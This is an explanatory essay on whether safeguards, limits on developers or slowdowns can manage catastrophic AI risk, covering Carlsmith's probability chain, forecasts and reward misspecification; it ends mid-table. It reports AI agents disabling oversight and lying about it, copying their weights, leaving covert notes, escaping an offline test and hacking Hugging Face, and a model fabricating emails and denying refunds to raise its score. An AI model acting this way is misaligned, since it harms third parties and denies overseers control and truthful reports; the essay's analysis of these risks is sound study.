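# Whether safeguards and limits on developers can manage the risks of advanced AI

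## The choice and what is being chosen between

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity. The concern is with advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the strongest current models, up to a "superintelligence" that would outperform human experts at nearly everything. Governments, companies and research funders already have to decide what to do about this risk, and they disagree. Some trust careful engineering and sensible rules to keep it small, and some of them also argue that AI research should not lose funding over scenarios that may never happen. Others think the risk is serious enough to slow or stop AI development.

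Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, call the worst catastrophes existential, meaning that humanity could not recover from them. These include a permanent dystopia as well as extinction. An engineered disease that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential. The distinction matters because someone who finds human extinction far-fetched may still have good reason to worry about such a disease.

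### How developers make a model, and how it becomes an agent

To make a current model, programmers build a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units whose connections each have an adjustable strength, or weight. Training then sets the weights, so programmers do not write the model's behaviour by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with contributions from over 100 experts, describes the process in stages.

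In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, and often images and sound. The network predicts what comes next in the text, and each wrong prediction leads to a small change in the weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has learned a lot about language and the world, but it mostly continues whatever text it receives.

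Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can come from people who say which of two answers they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

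A reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want, so a model can raise its score in ways they did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Part of the remedy is problem formulation, which means stating a system's goal and limits so that a system that meets them does what its designers intended.

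A model alone only turns input into output. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory and the ability to run code. A user types in a goal. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. The loop can run for a long time without anyone reading along. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it.

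Agents also write software, including the software used in AI research. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones, perhaps faster than people can check the results.

### Loss of control and misuse

An AI system could cause a catastrophe by doing something its operators do not want or by doing what a malicious user wants.

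Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or reverse. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would require a system that is capable of undermining human control, has a tendency to do so, and has been deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Laboratory work shows how this might begin. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. In at least one study a model also copied files, which the researchers had presented as its own code and weights, to a new server. All of this could be undone because it happened inside a test. An agent that did the same with real access to cloud computing could leave a running copy that its operators did not know about and could not switch off.

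The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, argues that such behaviour differs from the ordinary bugs developers fix as products mature. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's brief at length. A system that gives a wrong answer through ignorance or random error usually improves as it becomes more competent. When a system is misaligned, its actions work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, and more competence can make the problem worse by making the system better at pursuing that goal. The panel's example is an intrusion in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during internal testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* also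 attributes the break-in to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

Misuse means using an AI system to do harm on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues begin with an attack that did not involve AI. On 20 March 1995, five members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a toxic liquid on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world but had nowhere near the means to do it. The worry is that AI could make the next such group more capable. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They reason that the chance of an engineered pandemic grows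 in proportion to the number of people who can create pathogens, and that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over.

The proportionality is an assumption. Laboratory work takes materials and practical skill as well as knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to judge how much such material barriers still hold people back. Even so, several AI companies released new models with additional protections in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

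A remedy for misalignment may do nothing to prevent misuse, and vice versa. A perfectly obedient AI system, for example, would end misalignment but would still obey a group like Aum Shinrikyo. The two dangers can also combine, if somebody deliberately instructs a capable system to escape human control.

### The options, and who holds them

Most proposals come down to five courses of action, which a decision-maker can often combine.

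| Option | What changes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with safeguards | Development continues at full speed, and developers add technical measures that make harm less likely or less severe | Companies |
| Restrict developers | Rules or commitments limit what a developer may train, run or release | Legislatures; companies, by their own promise |
| Pace development | Capabilities grow more slowly, without a full stop, so that safety work can keep up | Companies, legislatures, groups of states |
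| Stop | Development of advanced AI halts, for a time or for good | Legislatures, groups of states; a company, for itself alone |
| Cut, keep or redirect funding | Research money shrinks, stays as it is, or moves towards safety | Research funders, legislatures, companies |

Companies can move fastest. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced a delay to the training of its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pre-training moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued and dozens of engineers switched from expanding capabilities to safety and related work (UA.News, 2026, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*). This combines pacing with some redirected funding. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the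 Frontier* (2026), Amodei had argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

A company's promise binds only that company, and only for as long as it chooses. The same is true of the accord that the heads of six firms signed with President Trump in September 2026. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord left open the possibility of later regulation, though Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

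Legislatures can make such measures compulsory. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a requirement for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with nearly the same access as employees. A regulator could also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

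The "stop" option has been proposed in the US Congress. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, describes companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both still in committee. They would pause work on AI systems whose training takes more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal review process is running, and they would ban superintelligence until Congress votes to lift the ban. Penalties would run up to 20 years in prison.

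A law in one country doesn't bind developers elsewhere, so some measures need several states to act together. So far states have agreed to little beyond talking. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* reports that in September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but did not agree to slow down. That same month, more than 20 countries signed an open letter saying that AI must remain under human control. The lack of an agreement to slow down matters to critics of a slowdown, some of whom argue in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that Chinese companies would overtake American ones. Smaller firms object separately that a freeze would lock in the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts.

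Research funders have the least influence over the most advanced systems. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and companies are investing heavily in that work themselves. If a public agency cut its AI grants, it would probably affect who studies these systems more than whether anyone builds them.

### Three claims about what to do

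The engineering claim is that good engineering and good rules can manage the risk. Developers would state the task carefully and build safeguards, and governments or the companies themselves would restrict what developers may do. Amodei writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small." He heads a company that builds these systems, so he has a stake in the answer.

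The funding claim is that nobody should cut research funding because of distant or unproven scenarios, a position already disputed in 2015. Frazier (2025) takes a similar view of legislation in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, urging Congress to stop US states from enforcing laws that treat the smallest possibility of existential disaster as grounds for extreme precaution.

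The precaution claim is that the stakes require more than safeguards, rules and steady funding, and may require slowing or stopping AI development. It draws on the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of proof is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Some critics similarly distrust current practice without invoking the principle. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, for example, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's standard of good practice "woefully inadequate".

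These positions do not match the table exactly. Amodei, for example, accepts the engineering claim, rejects a stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", and still wants to slow down.

### Why "speculative" and "distant" are different complaints

A risk can be speculative without being distant, and vice versa, though people who want to set a catastrophic scenario aside tend to call it both. A risk is speculative if the case for it rests mainly on argument and forecast, with little or no record of the harm itself. It is distant if any harm would come far in the future. Rising seas will still threaten coastal cities centuries from now, and the evidence for that is excellent. In 2025, companies thought the risk of a novice making a biological weapon with an AI system's help was near enough to guard against, although there was no known case of it.

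Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are each uncertain. They also note that the evidence is now robust for harms from AI-generated media, while for dangers that depend on future capabilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The kind of evidence for a risk can change, as it partly did for loss of control when the incidents of 2026 added real-world cases.

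The two complaints call for different replies. If a danger is distant, waiting may be sensible, provided that enough time remains to build protection before the danger arrives. If a danger is speculative, waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to gather evidence, and there may not be enough time for that if the danger is also near. A decision-maker can therefore make two errors: restricting something safe (needless restriction) or failing to restrict something dangerous (missed danger). Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

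## Judging whether a scenario is too speculative to act on

An AI catastrophe scenario is easier to judge in pieces than all at once, though people tend to label the whole scenario plausible or science fiction. An analyst can write it as a chain of steps, all of which must happen for the catastrophe to follow, and note whether the best support for each step is an argument, a laboratory result or a real event. The analyst can then give each step a rough probability, combine the probabilities, and work out which observations would change them and look for those.

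A laboratory result shows that something can happen under conditions researchers arranged, while a real event shows that it did happen, though perhaps for reasons that will not recur. An argument is usually weaker evidence than either, but it may be the only evidence available before a permanent harm occurs.

The final number is not a measurement. Its main use is to show two people who disagree which step they disagree about.

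### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out a well-known chain of premises about loss of control. It leaves out misuse. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

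Carlsmith asks what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%). The main doubt is whether collections of narrow tools could do the same work.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
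4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

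Most of the dispute is over the middle steps. On step 3, Carlsmith worries that training selects for behaviour that scores well while developers neither directly control nor understand the system's objectives. But testing should expose many faults, and liability and reputation give developers reason to be careful. On step 4, Carlsmith expects smaller failures to give warning first, but doubts that every developer in the world would heed them. Step 5 is a big jump, because societies recover from losses of a trillion dollars, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

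If the first two steps were certain, the product would rise only to about 10%, so an argument about whether such systems will exist by 2070 can at most double the original figure. Certainty about either step 3 or step 5 would multiply the original figure by two and a half. A legislator who hears two experts give very different totals should probably ask about steps 3 and 5 first.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to the six steps before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. The similar result is weaker confirmation than it looks because both calculations use the same six steps.

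### How the multiplication can mislead

Carlsmith's own tests show how uncertain the figure is. With low and high guesses for the steps, the answer ranged from roughly 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient that day.

Correlation between steps is one source of error. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened, but people find that hard to imagine and tend to use the probability they would give the step by itself. Suppose that controlling AI is either hard or easy, with even odds, and that three dangerous steps each have a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance, so multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The true chance of all three is about 36%, because they all depend on how hard AI is to control.

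The estimate also depends on how many steps the scenario is divided into. Few people like to assign a step a probability of 99%, so each extra step tends to lower the total. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%, even though each one looks nearly certain. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps instead of six and again got about 5%, but conceded that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six.

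The other big omission is alternative routes. A chain gives the probability of only one path to catastrophe, and there may be others. If three independent routes each had a 5% chance, the total would be about 14%. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound for this reason, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that break one of the premises. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* also objects that the framing treats safety as the default, which a series of failures must overturn. It argues that one could equally ask how many things must go right to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. The reviewer thinks the framing biases readers towards low numbers.

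Carlsmith also sees reasons for a lower estimate. He has a general sense that such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and he notes that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it.

### Testing the claim that the danger is distant

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed other AI researchers and concluded that few of them saw AI as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the survey had not asked whether AI was a threat. Its only question was when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% of respondents chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that beyond the foreseeable horizon and inferred that these respondents were not worried, but Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had given the same answer and was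 worried.

Dafoe and Russell compared this to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They also pointed to an earlier survey in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom did ask highly cited AI researchers about outcomes. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic on balance. Etzioni replied briefly that people should still judge claims about AI risk on data, and that time would tell.

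The majority in Etzioni's 2016 survey may still be right about the date, since 25 years from then is 2041. But the survey's results were not a reason to think the danger was small.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) made a later, more testable version of the argument. It accepted that building generally intelligent systems would be extremely risky until researchers made progress on misalignment. But it argued that there was plenty of time, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. It added that gains from larger training runs were shrinking, and cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

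Sixteen months later there was a good deal of evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish real research tasks without help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates depended heavily on the kind of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs (which is close to a technician's job), 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

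These figures overstate the change if researchers simply got better at choosing tasks that agents can do. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reported that OpenAI raised this possibility itself. The pre-training researchers on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For its successor in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that agents rarely did high-level planning.

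Open-ended research may be much harder for agents than tasks with a clear finish. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology in August 2026, described an experiment by a Princeton-led team. The team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model access, and six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped promising ideas early because of poor data, stopped with more than half of one budget unspent, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The team also acknowledged that it is known for scepticism about explosive progress.

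If agents never learn that kind of judgement, the lack of it could limit progress on everything else. When AI can do half of a project a hundred times faster but the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about twice as fast.

The Brookings commentary was right that agents had far to go, but its reason for expecting plenty of time no longer holds. Anyone who now says the danger is distant needs to argue that AI will lack research judgement for a long time, or that some other bottleneck will remain for as long.

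### What current forecasters expect

Published forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because different people were asked different questions.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update's main new evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put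 the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, which is a reason to take the news seriously and to be careful with the group's models.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and reports that the researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also warns against any plan that would fail if the crucial advances came after 2027.

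Surveys of larger groups tend to produce later dates for the broadest milestones. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in general. The latest AI Impacts survey covered 2,778 people who had presented work at leading AI conferences, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. They answered in 2023, before most of the evidence above existed.

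| Who answered, and when | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| The same group | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute survey, spring 2026 | AI that completes software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success | Median 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters), 2037 (public) |
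| The same survey | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it comes this century | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| The same respondents | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |

The last two rows are a reason to be wary of quoting a single date. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every occupation, yet the answers to the two wordings were 69 years apart. The range was narrower for questions about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group assigned three versions of the question at random, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%.

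Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Most claimed some experience in AI, and Epoch AI roughly summed them up as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, so their answers are little evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

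Individual forecasters also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people in every area, will arrive. During 2025, two AI Futures researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier.

A board or legislature can't settle this dispute, but it can act without doing so by checking whether its plan would work if the early dates were right and still be affordable if the late dates were right.

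### The Hugging Face incident

Unlike earlier laboratory tests, the break-in at Hugging Face had a real victim. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's findings, and a separate technical report gives more detail. Both come from the company responsible, though the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the findings. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that two outside research groups published reports on the same day.

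In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and offline. Some found a way to leave notes for each other in an internal software service and then to reach the internet through it. One OpenAI team noticed signs of this in late May, but the people who handled a resulting outage in early July did not understand what the notes meant. They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed.

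The tests measured hacking ability. In each test, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, though some tests may have had no solution. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. Those that were stuck began to look for answers on outside services, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, shared what they had found and divided up the work. Some agents read the board and refused to take part. Another wrote in its reasoning that the group should not harm real infrastructure, but carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO".

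The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and the credentials to the company's messaging platform, and some of the agents copied private test data into a public dataset. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The incident harmed computer systems, exposed private data, and added the cost of investigation and repairs.

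Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the decisive alarm until 19 July, and staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had sent the company an alert on 27 June.

OpenAI had run the tests without several protections that its customers' systems have, partly to see what the models could do. The missing protections included the standard instructions that steer a commercial model, an automatic reviewer for risky actions, and monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. When it repeated the tests with ChatGPT users' setup, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure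 fell more than a hundredfold.

### A warning, or bad training and bad security?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" because agents worked around technical controls and took dangerous actions that no human had directed. The company paused some of its training, and others called for a wider slowdown.

A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal offers a more ordinary explanation. The models had learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment, and switched off its standard safeguards. The essay argues that every high-profile incident so far has come from models in settings meant to test their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. It also argues that attention to extinction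 has drawn effort away from addressing misuse and other plausible catastrophes.

OpenAI's own findings support much of this. It saw complex cheating become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, which rewarded that behaviour. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer but kept attacking because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's version of the grading software would also check how they had found it.

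The two accounts therefore agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over how reassuring the causes are. Poor training is one way a system becomes misaligned, so tracing the behaviour to training does not make it harmless. That explanation is reassuring only if developers can reliably find and remove such habits, and OpenAI discovered much of this habit afterwards. The incident also differs from a test flight in an important way, because Hugging Face was hacked despite having no part in the test.

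Breakthrough Journal has a stronger case on scale. The agents were trying to pass a test. They got in each other's way, and OpenAI began shutting the tests down on the day of its July alarm. That is very far from a trillion dollars of damage, let alone the permanent loss of human control. But the incident is a real case of agents gathering access and credentials that nobody had authorised, a small version of Carlsmith's fourth step.

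Years without another such incident could mean that developers had solved the problem or that the systems had learned to hide it. Carlsmith predicted in 2021 that weaker systems would misbehave in visible ways, and that more capable ones would be better at judging when people would catch them. Penalising a system for lying, for example, may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect.

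### Finding what would change the estimate

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examined a chain of steps much like Carlsmith's, but separated having the wrong goals from seeking power to achieve them. This distinction is useful because a system can have the wrong goals without seeking power. The table below uses Carlsmith's original six steps and lists how strong the support for each was at the end of 2026 and what should change the estimate.

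| Step | Best support so far | What should move it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible | Real events, for part of the definition | Up: agents do good open-ended research. Down: progress stalls for years |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | Real events: OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October | Down: buyers come to prefer narrow tools |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | Laboratory results and the 2026 incident | Up: the behaviour returns after developers think they have fixed it. Down: new models stay within bounds even with safeguards removed |
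| 4. Unintended power-seeking causes vast damage | Argument, with much smaller real cases | Up: an escape that takes weeks to stop. Down: years of wide use under good monitoring, with only minor incidents |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | Argument | Up: agents keep running after serious attempts to shut them down. Down: defenders repeatedly contain very capable agents in realistic exercises |
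| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | Argument, partly about values | Little that anyone could observe in advance |

On this grading, it is no longer fair to call the whole scenario speculative, because the early steps are now supported by a record of what has happened. The later steps still rest on argument. Someone who now treats steps 1 and 2 as nearly certain, and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers, would put the probability of the whole scenario at a little under 10%. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on the action's downsides and what it would prevent.

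Agreeing on the tests before the results come in helps, because people are good at explaining away evidence afterwards. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that did this by asking 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect to happen to AI progress and to society, given hypothetical results. A research funder could similarly ask two advisers who disagree about step 3 which experimental result would halve or double their estimates, and then pay for that experiment.

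## Stating the task so that the system does what was meant

Carlsmith's third step, that safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, depends partly on how hard it is to tell a machine what to do. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) gave a fairly reassuring answer in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, arguing that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence describe people who failed to instruct a machine properly. Thomas Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Eric Horvitz directed a Microsoft research laboratory.

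Dietterich and Horvitz gave the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible. A car that obeyed literally might drive at 125 miles an hour and endanger everyone else on the road. They wanted AI systems to reason about what people intend, check whether most people would find the requested behaviour normal or reasonable, and stop to "ask for directions" when necessary.

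They did not consider the problem solved, and listed bad instructions as one of five near-term risks, along with programming errors, cyberattacks, clumsy handovers of control between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wages. They doubted that a machine could set off an "intelligence explosion" by redesigning itself, because of known limits on what computers can work out efficiently. But they wanted researchers to study loss of control, even if the risk was very small and far off. They also pointed out that a system in charge of weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being very intelligent.

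Dietterich (2015) did not rely on good instructions alone either. *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* breaks such an explosion into four steps. A system would have to experiment on the world, discover shortcuts that make hard computations easier, design new computing systems, and give those systems the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He thought only the last step was dangerous, and that it was easy to prevent because engineers limit the resources of new devices every day. Preventing it has looked harder since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that should have kept them offline.

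The worry about instructions is much older than either essay. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, illustrated it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In a third example, a machine learns military strategy from war games whose scoring rules do not match what the country wants, and it destroys the country while winning on points.

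Wiener advised making sure that the purpose put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He said this was necessary when the machine acts too fast, or too irreversibly, for anyone to step in, a condition that people often leave out when they repeat the warning. If people can watch and correct a machine as it works, the instructions can be somewhat wrong at the start.

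### Points instead of a finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of a reward that only imitates the intended goal. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used those points as the reward because they assumed a high score would go with a good race.

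The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as a problem with "reward shaping". An untrained agent may almost never finish a race by luck, so a reward for finishing gives it very little feedback to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, but these can change which behaviour scores best, as they did here. A known fix is to reward progress and deduct the same amount when progress is lost, so that going round in a circle earns nothing. This only works if the designer can measure progress, which is easy on a racecourse but hard in most of the jobs people want AI systems to do.

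Even a small helper reward can do damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which an agent can either stay at a stepping stone or go on to the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 points, but the agent then has to wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again, so going for the goal averages roughly 0.1 points per step. If the designer gives 5 points for each step spent at the stepping stone, a twentieth of the goal's value, the best-scoring agent stays there forever.

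*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives mostly discouraging results on whether a designer could find a stand-in reward that is always safe to maximise. A pair of rewards is "unhackable" if no change in behaviour can raise the stand-in while lowering the true one. If the agent can choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, two rewards that rank behaviours differently can be unhackable only if one of them gives every behaviour the same score. Otherwise, some change in behaviour would raise the stand-in and lower the true reward, though the proof doesn't establish how likely training is to find it. Useful unhackable pairs exist when the agent has a limited set of behaviours to choose from, so narrowing what a system can do may help where perfecting its reward cannot.

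Ten years after the boat race, a leading commercial model did something similar. *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a test by the AI safety start-up Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and is scored on its final bank balance. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came third, behind two OpenAI models. It fabricated confirmation emails, refused refunds for faulty goods, took advantage of mistakes in invoices and lied to suppliers. In one case it concluded in its written reasoning that it should ignore a customer's refund request because paying would lower its score.

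Nobody lost real money, and the test does reward profit. But the case doesn't fit the 2015 diagnosis well. The literal-minded car has no sense of what people consider reasonable, whereas a model trained on a huge amount of human writing has plenty of information about how honest shopkeepers treat refunds. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that the group should not harm real infrastructure, and then carried on. Better inference about what people intend would not have fixed that, because somebody also has to make sure that the system acts on what it infers.

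### What an incomplete goal leaves out

The boat's designers could have fixed the reward once they saw what the boat did in the lagoon. A more general worry is that any list of goals will leave something out, and that a powerful enough system will sacrifice whatever is missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this happens in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

In one model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of the features, and the machine maximizes that objective.

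Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designer tells the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality only. A limit on users' attention and screen space requires the squares of the four numbers to add up to no more than 100. With a made-up starting point, the sums come out like this:

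| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score the system maximises | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
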